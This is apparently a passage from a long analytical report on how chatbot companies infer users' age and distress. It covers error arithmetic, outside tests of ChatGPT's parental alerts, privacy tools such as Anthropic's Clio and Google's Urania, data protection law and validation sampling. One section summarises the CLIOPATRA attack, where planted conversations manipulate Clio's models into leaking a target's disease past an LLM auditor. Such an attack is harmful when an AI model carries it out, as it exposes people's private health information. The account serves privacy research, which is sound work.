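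A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same users showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and about 7.5% if each week's users were drawn independently from all users. The true share must lie between these extremes, and a company would have to follow accounts over time to find it.

OpenAI identifies these signs using detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the features of sensitive conversations and to good and bad replies. The mental health guide covers severe signs of psychosis and mania as well as milder ones, such as isolated delusions. Mental health experts reviewed the definitions. The results are still counts of conversations that match a written description, and nobody examined the users to see whether they were psychotic or suicidal.

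Psychiatrists and psychologists rated whether more than 1,800 of ChatGPT's replies were desirable, and OpenAI reports that they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Their agreement about whether a user was in danger might be higher or lower, and OpenAI's post gives no figure for it.

Even the 71% to 77% agreement on replies can't be interpreted properly without knowing how often the clinicians approved them. Two clinicians who each approved 80% of replies at random would still agree 68% of the time.

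The estimates also show why human reviewers can't read every worrying conversation. Users with signs of suicidal planning alone would number 1.35 million a week, or about 8,000 an hour. A small team can meet a one-hour target only if it reviews a tiny fraction of them. Restricting review to users with a linked parent or a trusted contact would achieve much of the necessary reduction, but people with nobody to notify, such as Maria, would then get only the automated responses.

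### How false flags accumulate

As the first section showed, a small error rate per message can become a large one per account. If a classifier wrongly flags each harmless message with probability *f*, and the errors are independent, the chance that a user gets at least one false flag in *n* harmless messages is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With *f* = 0.1% and *n* = 500, this is about 39%. Someone who sends ten messages a day would reach 500 in 50 days.

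The obvious remedy is to require more than one flag. Under the same assumptions, the results after 500 harmless messages would be:

| Flags required | Share of users wrongly marked |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 1.4% |

A system that requires three flags before review will miss someone who mentions suicide once, however plainly. This is serious if a first disclosure is also the only one. Requiring more flags also does little for people the system repeatedly flags by mistake, such as the novelist, who will soon collect three. A better rule could consider severity as well as number, so that one explicit statement of a plan would be enough for review, while vague remarks would have to accumulate.

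Checking the wider conversation can also reduce false flags. If that check dismisses 95% of them, the chance of at least one false flag remaining after 500 messages falls from 39% to about 2.5%. But each added stage also misses some real cases, as in two-stage age detection. If the message classifier, the conversation check and the human reviewer each recognise 90% of the real cases that reach them, together they find 73%.

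Precision is also lower for messages than for users, because real cases make up a smaller share of messages. If that share were 0.05%, a classifier with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would have a precision of about 31%.

### Common Sense Media's test of parental alerts

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, published the most detailed outside test of ChatGPT's parental alerts on 7 October 2026. It created more than a dozen new free accounts with teenage birth dates and linked each to a parent's account. Testers played four invented teenagers aged 13 to 17. One was suicidal, one was self-harming and two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted set times, from under five minutes to 45 minutes, and up to an hour for two of the characters. All of them contained explicit disclosures from the first few exchanges, but no parent received an alert.

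The institute did receive four alerts in its longer tests, which ran for weeks. Before ChatGPT for Teens launched, testers sent 990 prompts from an account registered to a 13-year-old. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 541 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. Two alerts arrived, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from a second account, and 251 of them called for a crisis resource. Two more alerts arrived, both within an hour of the testers raising crisis-level subjects. The alerts didn't give the time of the conversation, and no more came as the testers continued.

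Two alerts for 251 prompts should not be read as a recall of 0.8%, because once a parent knows that a child is in crisis, a separate alert for every worrying sentence would add little. The new accounts are better evidence because each represents a separate teenager in crisis. If 12 independent accounts had all been ready to send alerts, a system with a recall of about 22% or more for such conversations would have had a 5% chance or less of sending none.

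*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (ABC News, 2026) reports OpenAI's objection that most of the testing may have started and finished before the parental controls were active. It also notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI. OpenAI told Tech Times UK that linking accounts can take several hours because it checks the adult's identity to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong person (*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026). Once the accounts are linked, it has committed to sending alerts in under an hour.

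The institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours, the approximate minimum OpenAI had given it, and others for longer. It stands by its conclusions, but the objection weakens the test because the institute doesn't say how many accounts had been linked long enough. If only six had, the same calculation would allow a recall of up to about 39%. That would still be poor for disclosures this explicit, and the linking delay can't easily explain an alert that came three days late.

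The Youth AI Safety Institute concludes that alerts depend more on an account's accumulated history than on the severity of what a teenager writes. This is plausible, since a system that required several flags would behave this way. But the new accounts were free, while the post-launch alerts the institute shows came from a paid account. The older accounts had also sent hundreds of prompts, so a system with a small, constant chance of reacting to each prompt would have had many more opportunities to send an alert. To separate these explanations, testers could use accounts of the same type, all linked for several days. Half would send ordinary homework questions for a few weeks and the other half would have sensitive conversations, before all of them made the same disclosure.

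The institute compares ChatGPT with mental health apps designed for teenagers. In its earlier tests of those apps, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Such an app has far fewer users, and a larger share of them are likely to be in distress, so it can reasonably act on weaker evidence. Still, the comparison shows that a company can alert parents or guardians quickly if it designs its service to do so.

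The test also measured how often ChatGPT itself directed teenagers to help. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of responses to crisis prompts before the launch and 23% afterwards. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%, although ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. The institute acknowledges that the underlying model may have changed between the two periods, so the new teen settings may not have caused these differences.

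*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its own larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the period. Both findings could be true, because the number of hotlines displayed can rise when more teenagers discuss these subjects, even if ChatGPT offers one in a smaller share of the conversations that need it. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing that share.

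Alerts also can't reach the parents of teenagers who, like Maria, are in the adult version. Even if age prediction moved her to ChatGPT for Teens, her mother would get no alerts until she and Maria linked their accounts. OpenAI told Fried that a prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users get some added protection in the meantime, though less than in the teen version. Two weeks is a long time for a teenager in crisis. The delay also means that the institute's seven-day test of age prediction may have ended before the system was due to decide.

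### A smaller test in four countries

A second group, the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, released its report *Safety Not Found* in November 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) relays the group's conclusion that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. The article calls the group the Center for Countering Digital Harm.

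Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan for an Account* (2026) describes a test of alerts to parents. Researchers registered four accounts with birth dates that made the users 13, one each in Ireland, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada, and linked each to an adult's account in the same region. They then tested the accounts on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and substance abuse. The Irish parent received two alerts, the British parent one, and the American and Canadian parents none. All three alerts were about suicide and self-harm.

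With only one account per country, the differences between countries may be due to chance. OpenAI had announced alerts only for suicide, self-harm, violent activity and, from August 2026, eating disorders. Parents might well want to know about drug use too, but the lack of an alert about it doesn't break OpenAI's promises or show that the classifier failed to detect it. The lack of any alert about eating disorders is more significant, and it matches what happened on the institute's new accounts.

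The two tests are good evidence that parents shouldn't take the absence of an alert as a sign that their child is safe. They don't give a precise estimate of recall, and they don't measure false alarms, because all the conversations were meant to look dangerous. A fair test would also include teenagers who are worried about a friend, writing a short story or studying *Romeo and Juliet*. If OpenAI lowered its threshold to pass tests made up only of crises, it could alarm many parents for no reason.

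### Distress in other languages and idioms

Both groups tested accounts in countries where most people speak English, and the Youth AI Safety Institute ran all of its tests from the San Francisco Bay Area. The results may not apply to Maria, who writes in Portuguese. Each of OpenAI's estimates is a single worldwide figure, which could hide large differences between languages.

People describe distress in different terms. A Brazilian teenager who writes "quero sumir" ("I want to disappear") may be embarrassed about something at school or may be thinking of suicide. Shona speakers in Zimbabwe may describe depression or anxiety as *kufungisisa*, "thinking too much", which sounds harmless in a literal translation. In many cultures, people are more likely to mention headaches, exhaustion or a tight chest than sadness. Exaggeration causes false alarms, as when a pupil writes that homework makes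 them want to die.

A classifier trained mostly on English could therefore miss real crises in one language and flag ordinary complaints in another. Translating English test messages into Portuguese wouldn't reveal these errors, because the translations would carry over English ways of describing distress. Test messages for each language should come from people who speak it, and clinicians who work in that language should label them.

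Unequal recall would also distort comparisons between countries. Suppose that equal shares of English and Portuguese speakers are in crisis, but the classifier finds 90% of the English cases and 45% of the Portuguese ones. If there were no false positives, crises would appear twice as common among English speakers. A company that assigned reviewers according to those figures would give too few to Portuguese speakers, whose crises the classifier was already missing more often.

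OpenAI consults physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries, which should help it define the signs of distress more broadly. But the number of countries doesn't show how many conversations the clinicians have checked in each language. Human reviewers also need to know the idioms, and a one-hour target is harder to meet at night in a language that few of them speak. The suggested helpline may also be unsuitable, because Claude's banner selects services by the user's location. A Brazilian student in Dublin, for example, may get the number of an Irish helpline where nobody speaks Portuguese.

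## Computing the inferences without exposing conversations

A system that infers users' traits can expose the text of a conversation, the inferred trait, or the link between either of these and a person. In Maria's case, the text is what she wrote about self-harm, the trait might be "under 18" or "possibly suicidal", and the link is her account. Protecting one of these doesn't protect the others. ChatGPT's message to a trusted contact includes no transcript, but the contact still learns that the user talked about self-harm. Anyone who can open Maria's account settings can see whether OpenAI treats her as under 18.

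Zaman and Garimella found that redacted conversations still reveal users' traits, so removing names isn't enough to protect privacy. Companies therefore also restrict who can read the text, limit what published results can reveal, or divide the data between organisations.

### Clio

Anthropic's Clio, which the company renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, uses language models to read conversations so that analysts don't have to. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

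Suppose the sample includes one of Maria's algebra conversations. A small Claude model extracts facets, which are attributes such as the topic, the language and the number of turns. It is instructed to leave out private information, so the topic might be "help with solving quadratic equations". Another program converts each topic summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups the embeddings into clusters. A larger Claude model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and short description for it, again without private details.

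Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. Finally, a model rates each description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that score below 3. A score of 3 means the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. Analysts see the remaining titles, descriptions and totals. In 2024, a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

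Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages, and it assigned 94% of them to the correct topic out of 20. Its accuracy was 84% on a second set about harmful subjects. Staff also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors were in long conversations with several topics, where the model left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. For example, if Maria mentioned self-harm during an hour of algebra, the summary might omit the algebra.

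These figures apply to topics, not to traits or moods. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers not to cite them for questions about users' emotional states, which Anthropic never validated. It also warns that Claude will answer for every conversation unless the question allows "not applicable". Asking "How distressed is this user?" without that option could therefore produce distress levels for conversations that contain no evidence either way.

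To test how well Clio protects privacy, Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate 5,000 conversations for private information at successive stages of processing. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. The rating model had been 98% accurate on 1,237 test examples. But Clio's auditor works the same way, so the test could miss the same leaks as Clio.

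The protections also apply only when Anthropic uses Clio for research. For safety work, the company switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the audit. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that staff can then link the results to individual accounts. Only a few authorised employees can see these results, and Tamkin and colleagues say Anthropic takes no automated action based on clusters alone.

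### An attack on a copy of Clio

Every stage of Clio except the minimum cluster size relies on a model to recognise private information or follow instructions. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an attacker could exploit this, using a local copy of Clio and a mix of real public conversations and synthetic medical ones. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and added conversations designed to manipulate the models. The attacker could then identify the target's disease from the published descriptions in up to 65% of cases, and the attacker's answers were almost never wrong. Auditing by a language model failed to catch major leaks.

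Anthropic had meanwhile let three outside research groups use the tool to study about 250,000 Claude conversations each. Before publishing the results, it gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. The privacy researchers identified nobody, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic considers planted conversations a possible but impractical threat, because an attacker wouldn't know the sampling dates in advance and few planted conversations would be sampled. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design early.

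Anthropic's better argument for studies like these is that they only sample conversations. If a study includes one conversation in 1,000 and drops clusters with fewer than 50, the attacker would have to plant about 49,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample, and a target's single conversation would still have only a 0.1% chance of being included. But a company that analysed every conversation on a small service would not have this protection.

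### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change a published result, whatever an attacker knows or does. The guarantee doesn't depend on a model recognising private information. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition. Let *x* and *x′* be two datasets that differ by one record, and let *M* be a randomised method of producing a result. The method is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *E*,

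Pr[*M*(*x*) in *E*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*x′*) in *E*] + *δ*

The parameter *ε* (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller value is stricter. A second parameter, *δ*, is a small allowance for exceeding the limit. If each user has one record, *δ* is zero and *ε* is 0.1, any published result is at most 1.11 times as likely with Maria's record as without it. With *ε* = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with *ε* = 5 it is 148.

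The usual way to publish a private count is to add random noise. If each person can change the count by at most one, noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/*ε* is enough. About 95% of the time, this noise moves the count by no more than 3/*ε* in either direction. Suppose a company publishes how many users it flagged for distress, with 40,000 in Brazil and 12 in a small island country:

| True count | Usual range with *ε* = 1 | Usual range with *ε* = 0.1 |
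|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 39,997 to 40,003 | 39,970 to 40,030 |
| 12 | 9 to 15 | −18 to 42 |

The noise is the same size for both countries because one person can change either count by one. Even the stricter setting causes an error of less than 0.1% in Brazil's count, but it makes the island's count useless, and about one time in six the published figure would be zero or negative.

Repeated publication weakens the guarantee because the values of *ε* add up. Someone who appears in twelve monthly tables, each with *ε* = 1, has a combined *ε* of 12.

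Differential privacy also doesn't prevent inferences from general patterns, which a study would find with or without any one person's data. If a study shows that most people who ask about algebra on weekday evenings are minors, anyone who knows that Maria does this can guess that she is a minor.

### Urania

Google's Urania applies this guarantee to summaries of conversations. It begins much like Clio, with summaries and embeddings, but adds noise when it forms the clusters and when it counts their members. A model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes each cluster's description from only the most frequent keywords. That model never receives the conversations, so it can't copy private details from them.

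*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) used Urania to analyse prompts for making and editing images, which often concern users' families. According to the study, the method stays private even if sensitive text gets into the keywords, because the final summaries won't contain it.

This protection removes much of the detail. At the loosest privacy setting that Liu and colleagues tested, Urania produced about 3,700 clusters and covered 72% of the topics found by a version without privacy protection. At the strictest, it produced 300 clusters and covered 8%. Language models comparing summaries preferred the private ones 62% to 70% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they were good, since both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when scored separately.

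Even the strictest setting was fairly loose, with a total *ε* of 5 across clustering, cluster sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list. The loosest setting totals 17, which allows a factor of about 24 million. These are worst-case limits, and real attacks may achieve far less. In a simple test by Liu and colleagues, Urania resisted attack better than their simplified copy of Clio.

The guarantee also covers each conversation separately rather than all of a user's conversations together. For someone with 60 conversations, the median in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's collection, an *ε* of 5 for each would add up to 300, which gives no protection in practice. Liu and colleagues leave user-level protection to future work, but for a simple count, a company can provide that protection now by counting each user only once.

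### The clean room in OpenAI's usage study

Chatterji and colleagues used a data clean room to compare how people in different occupations use ChatGPT without seeing anyone's employment record. Nobody on the team read users' messages either; automated classifiers sorted them after OpenAI had removed identifying details.

According to Harvard's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*, an outside vendor held the data and the researchers could run only queries approved in advance. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* adds that results had to cover at least 100 users. This prevents a researcher from looking up one person's job and how they use ChatGPT.

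The minimum of 100 appears to be a convention rather than the result of a risk calculation. PPC Land's *Clean room* reports that advertising clean rooms commonly use similar minimums, though Amazon publishes no single figure for its own.

A minimum group size doesn't stop someone from learning about one person by subtracting one result from another. Suppose one query finds that 31 of 101 teachers asked ChatGPT about their health. A second query leaves out the only teacher in a particular town and finds 30 of the remaining 100. Both groups are large enough, but the difference shows that the excluded teacher asked about their health. Whoever approves the queries therefore has to consider them together, or the clean room has to add noise to the results.

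Anthropic describes a similar problem with categories it suppresses because they are too small. If 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium frustration, the remaining conversation must show high frustration. The company doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or group.

### Phones, secure hardware and outside age checks

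A classifier can also run on the user's device and send only its result to the company. Apple's Communication Safety feature does something similar by checking images on a child's device for nudity without giving Apple access to them. Running the classifier on Maria's device would do little to protect her conversations, because OpenAI's servers have to receive her messages for ChatGPT to answer them. On-device classification is more useful for evidence the company doesn't already have, such as a face scan. However, a user who controls the device may be able to change the result.

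Secure hardware, or a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor whose memory the server's operator can't normally read. Outsiders can verify which program is running in it. A company could run a distress classifier there and release only a flag or a total with random noise added. PPC Land describes an advertising standard from February 2025, ADMaP, that combines such hardware with private set intersection, a way for two organisations to find the customers they share without revealing the others.

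The hardware protects data only while it stays inside. If the company also stores the conversations on ordinary servers, staff with access to those servers can read them. Hardware flaws can also leak data, and the flag reveals something about the user.

An outside age check, such as Persona's for ChatGPT, keeps identity data and conversations at separate companies. Someone who broke into one company's systems would therefore not get both, although a court could order each company to hand over what it has.

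The birth date that Persona may send is still more than OpenAI needs for the decision. People aged 18 to 80 have about 23,000 possible birth dates, so a date can help identify someone in another database, while "over 18" hardly narrows the search. OpenAI uses verified birth dates to move teenagers to the adult version when they turn 18. Persona could support this by sending only the date when the teen restrictions should end, rounded up to the next month or quarter because the exact date would reveal the teenager's birth date.

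### Decisions about one person

A safety system's decision about Maria can't be differentially private in the way a published count can, because it has to depend on what she wrote. Differential privacy would require the chance of an alert to be almost the same with or without the conversation about self-harm in her history, but a useful detector has to be much more likely to raise an alert when that conversation is included.

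Suppose the detector has 90% recall, so it sends no alert 10% of the time when the conversation is present. With *ε* = 1 and *δ* = 0, the chance of no alert when the conversation is absent can be at most 2.7 times as high, or about 27%. The false positive rate must therefore be at least 73%. A detector with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% is 900 times as likely to send an alert when the conversation is present, so it needs an *ε* of at least 6.8.

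Differential privacy can protect the people whose conversations a company uses to train the classifier by limiting how much any one person's data affects it, which makes that data harder to extract. The classifier's output for a user will still depend on that user's messages.

For the decision itself, the company has to rely on ordinary limits on access and use. It can record only the result it needs, delete it soon, restrict who can see it and keep it out of other systems, such as advertising. These measures depend on the company following its own rules, which can change. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues listed the lack of analysis by geography among Clio's safeguards, but Anthropic's Economic Index now compares Claude use between countries.

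### Errors that privacy rules can hide

Privacy rules that suppress results for small groups often hide the groups for which a classifier works worst. Under a 100-user minimum, for example, Zaman and Garimella couldn't have published their finding that the model recognised none of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

Adding noise would have obscured less in this case than a fixed minimum. With *ε* = 1, the published number of correct answers would usually have been within three of zero, so readers could still have seen that recall was at most about 5%. With *ε* = 0.1, recall could have appeared to be as high as 50%. A company that wants to reveal failures in small groups may therefore do better with moderate noise than with a fixed minimum, if it publishes few enough results to keep the total *ε* low.

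Combinations of traits are harder still. *SHIP* (2026), which compares differentially private methods for finding patterns, notes that earlier work mostly treats each attribute separately. Separate error rates for women and for Pakistanis wouldn't reveal that a classifier fails mainly on Pakistani women.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The outside groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude conversations, which are less casual. Anthropic removed the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

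Aggregated results can still reveal some errors. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged conversations in each cluster with another Claude model's rating of how concerning the cluster was. The classifiers wrongly flagged job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and they missed translations of sexually explicit text. But the comparison treated that model's ratings as correct, so it couldn't reveal errors that the model and the classifiers both made. It also can't detect failures too rare to form a cluster.

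A ban on collecting sensitive traits creates a similar problem. A company that has no record of users' ethnicity can't directly calculate whether its distress classifier misses more people from one ethnic group. The EU's AI Act makes an exception that allows some developers to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if they follow strict safeguards.

### Inferred traits in data protection law

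Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an inference about an identifiable person is personal data. The regulation defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person such as health, behaviour or location, so age prediction would count as profiling. Profiling is legal if the company has a permitted ground for it and informs users. If that ground is the company's "legitimate interests", users have a right to object.

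Stricter rules apply to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Closing an account that someone relies on for work might qualify. Moving an adult to the teen version is a less obvious case, especially if they can reverse it quickly.

The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, including health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation. Age, gender and country aren't on the list, but a label such as "possibly suicidal" probably counts as health data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the protection also covers data that reveal such a trait indirectly. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it added that the protection applies even if the information is incorrect. So a novelist wrongly flagged as suicidal would probably have the same protection as someone in crisis.

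A company needs explicit consent or another exception to process special categories of personal data. The exception for protecting someone's life applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. It suits an unconscious patient better than routine scanning of every user's messages for distress, which would probably need a different justification.

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, but removing names isn't enough to make data anonymous. According to Anthropic's summary, draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board set three conditions: no combination of attributes can be unique to one person, nobody can be able to match the data to information about the same person elsewhere, and the data can't support a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual. The British regulator's test is whether a "motivated intruder", a competent person using public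 resources, could identify someone. Large clusters may meet these standards, but complete chat histories with the names removed probably don't.

US rules differ by state. Under California's privacy law, inferences used to build a consumer profile are personal information, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see the inferences a business has made about them. From January 2027, California will also require notices and opt-outs for some automated decisions, mainly in areas such as employment, housing, lending and healthcare, so the requirements would probably not apply to placing a user in a teen version of a chatbot.

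Washington's health privacy law expressly covers health information that an algorithm infers from other data, so it could apply to a distress flag. Colorado requires consent for sensitive inferences, including those about mental health, with a narrow exception for people over 13. The exception requires, among other conditions, that the purpose be obvious to a reasonable consumer and that the company not share the inference and delete it within 24 hours of finishing the processing. A distress flag that only triggers a helpline banner might meet these conditions, but one kept for months or sent to an outside reviewer would not.

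## Testing an inference against the truth

A company can find out how often its inferences are wrong only by comparing them with a more accurate record of the same people. A validation study should state the claim being tested, choose the ground truth, draw a sample, report errors by group, test the system as deployed, and let outsiders check the result.

### State the claim

To be testable, a claim about a classifier has to specify the trait, the unit, the population and the use. The claim that an age classifier is "95% accurate" can't be tested because it doesn't specify what was counted and for whom. A testable claim about ChatGPT's age prediction might be: "Of accounts in Brazil whose owners are under 18 but gave an adult birth date, the system moves at least 80% to the teen version within 14 days, and it moves no more than 2% of adults' accounts."

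Each part of the claim affects how it must be tested. Testing a claim about accounts requires the account owner's age, while testing one about conversations requires the age of whoever was typing. The 14 days matter because OpenAI says a prediction can take up to two weeks. For a usage study, the company could make a much weaker claim, such as that its estimate of the share of users who are minors is within one percentage point of the true share.

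A claim about distress also needs to specify the time it refers to. A clinician can read a conversation and judge whether someone should review it, but reading alone can't establish whether the user was in danger when the message arrived.

The tester should set the pass mark before seeing any results, since the law rarely supplies one. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues found no acceptable error rate in regulations or earlier studies, so they chose their own. They set limits of 5% for answers that placed a child over 13 and 1% for answers that placed a child over 18.

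### Choose the ground truth

Every source of ground truth contains errors, and it matters most whether the classifier makes the same ones. Shared errors make the classifier look better than it is, while unrelated errors in the labels make a good classifier look worse than it is.

Typed birth dates are easy to collect, but they are wrong for minors who claim to be adults, the people an age classifier is meant to find. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 accounts belong to minors, and 333 of those minors typed an adult date. A perfect classifier flags all 1,000, but a test against typed dates counts the 333 as false positives and reports a precision of 67%. The same test would give a perfect score to a program that copied the typed dates and missed all 333.

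**Verified documents** are much better evidence of age, but the people who provide them may not be representative of everyone flagged. Suppose a system flags 1,000 accounts as belonging to minors and 400 of them do, so its true precision is 40%. If 70% of the 600 adults and 2% of the 400 minors appeal and verify their age, 420 of those 428 people will be adults. Precision calculated from the appeals alone would be about 2%. If the company instead assumed that everyone who didn't appeal was a minor, its estimate would be 58%.

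A better study would offer to pay a random sample of flagged and unflagged users to verify their age. Some would still decline, so the tester should calculate the results twice, once counting everyone who declined as a minor and once counting them all as adults. Even then, an identity document shows only the account owner's age, and someone else may be using the account.

**Surveys linked to usage logs** can reach people without identity documents and cover gender or mood as well as age. Users are more likely to answer honestly if the company commits not to restrict accounts because of their answers. But few people may respond, and heavy users may be overrepresented. The company also can't promise to ignore answers about distress, because a respondent who reports a plan to kill themselves needs help, and the lack of that promise changes what people are willing to disclose.

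**Donated chat histories**, such as those Zaman and Garimella collected, combine real conversations with survey answers. They come only from people willing to share them, who may first delete the most sensitive chats.

**Synthetic dialogues** come with labels, but the labels record only what the designer intended. Zhang and colleagues used different families of scenarios for training and testing so that a classifier could not succeed by remembering a scenario.

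**Annotators' guesses** are the easiest labels to obtain for existing text. But when annotators read the same words as the classifier, comparing their labels with its output shows only whether the classifier agrees with readers. Annotators may also disagree with each other. The 50 readers in Zhang and colleagues' study had a kappa of 0.405, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

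Namvarpour and colleagues used a classifier to find teenagers' posts on Reddit. It had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.74 on 1,000 labelled posts, but nobody had verified the writers' ages, and the paper doesn't identify who labelled the posts. If the labels came from reading the posts, a 16-year-old who complained about a chatbot outage without mentioning school or parents would look like an adult to both the annotator and the classifier. The test would count that miss as a correct answer, so the true recall is probably below 0.74.

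The test posts also seem to differ from the posts the classifier was used on in the study. The published figures imply that about 311 of the 1,000 test posts were labelled "teenager" and that the classifier flagged about 241, or 24%. In the study, it flagged 6,511 of 9,884 posts, or 66%. If its recall and false positive rate were the same as in the test, teenagers must have written about 89% of the study posts. If teenagers wrote only 31%, as in the test, and recall was unchanged, precision was about 35%. The true share written by teenagers could be anywhere between 31% and 89%. Testing the classifier on a random sample of the 9,884 posts would have avoided this uncertainty.

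For distress, annotators may be the best source available. Clinicians who label conversations should not see the classifier's score, which could influence them, and the company should describe the result as agreement with clinicians.

### Sample the cases the classifier did not flag

A random sample of flagged cases is enough to estimate precision. Recall also depends on the cases the classifier missed, which are scattered among a much larger number of unflagged ones.

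Suppose a million accounts have adult birth dates and a classifier flags 50,000 of them. The company checks 1,000 flagged accounts at random and finds that 400 belong to minors, so the classifier has correctly flagged about 20,000 minors. If 1% of the 950,000 unflagged accounts also belong to minors, the classifier has missed 9,500 and its recall is 68%. If the share is 0.1%, its recall is 95%. The company can't tell whether recall is 68% or 95% without a precise estimate of the very small share of unflagged accounts that belong to minors.

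Let *p* be the share of missed cases among the unflagged, and *d* the acceptable margin of error as a fraction of *p*. For 95% confidence, the number of unflagged cases to check is roughly

*n* = 1.96² × (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *d*²)

| Missed cases among the unflagged | Cases to check for a margin of ±50% | Cases to check for a margin of ±20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,500 | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 15,000 | 96,000 |
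| 0.015% | 102,000 | 640,000 |

The last row is close to what testing a detector of suicidal planning would require. If 0.15% of users show signs of such planning and the detector finds 90% of them, the users it misses are about 0.015% of all users. A single test would mean having clinicians read 640,000 users' conversations, which no company could do.

Finding no misses in a small sample is also weak evidence that misses are rare. When a random sample of *n* cases contains no misses, the true share could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. If a company checked 300 unflagged accounts and found no minors, minors could still hold up to about 1% of unflagged accounts. In the example above, recall could then be as low as 68%.

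Testers can save work by sampling unflagged cases with high scores more heavily, since misses are most likely there, and then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose 50,000 unflagged accounts scored just below the threshold and 15% of them belong to minors, while the other 900,000 unflagged accounts include only 2,000 minors. Checking 600 accounts from the first group and 1,400 from the second would estimate the total number of missed minors with a margin of error of about ±28%. A simple random sample would need about 4,900 accounts for the same margin.

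A study still has to include the low-scoring group. Lee's 17-year-old who wrote like an adult would probably get a low score, and a study that sampled only users with scores near the threshold would miss people like him.

### Report errors by group and by age

An overall error rate describes the mix of people in the test as much as it describes the classifier. Australia's government-funded trial of age checks gives a clear example. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) reports how often systems that estimate age from a face accepted people as 16 or over:

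| True age | Tests | Accepted as 16 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 1,438 | 25% |
| 13 | 1,245 | 38% |
| 14 | 1,329 | 59% |
| 15 | 374 | 73% |
| 16 | 770 | 86% |
| 17 | 901 | 91% |

The error rate was 43% for everyone under 16 combined, but 73% for 15-year-olds, who are probably more likely than 12-year-olds to try to pass as 16. A test of chat-based age prediction should likewise report results separately for each year of age from about 15 to 20, because a system can score well overall by recognising 13-year-olds and 40-year-olds.

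Results should also be reported separately by country and by language, since a Brazilian student in Dublin shares a country with most Irish users but not a language. For gender inferred from names, it is useful to group results by naming system, such as romanised Chinese names or Sikh names. If the sample is large enough, results should also be reported for combinations of groups, such as 17-year-olds who write in Portuguese.

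Testing each group separately is expensive because it takes many participants. If recall is about 80%, estimating it to within five percentage points takes about 250 users per group who are actually minors, so testing ten languages would take 2,500. Large failures can still show up in small groups, as they did among the 59 users aged 45 or over in Zaman and Garimella's study. Privacy rules may limit what can be published about such groups, so testers should agree before the study on what they will be able to publish.

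Each error rate needs an interval that accounts for repeated measurements of the same person. Stewart and colleagues asked the model Nemotron whether 28 children were over 13, several times for each child. Of the 81 usable responses, 39.5% were yes. Treating the responses as independent would give a 95% interval of about 29% to 50%. They resampled by child rather than by response, which gave 26% to 54%. The same applies to conversations, since 60 chats from one teenager contain much less information about teenagers in general than one chat from each of 60 teenagers.

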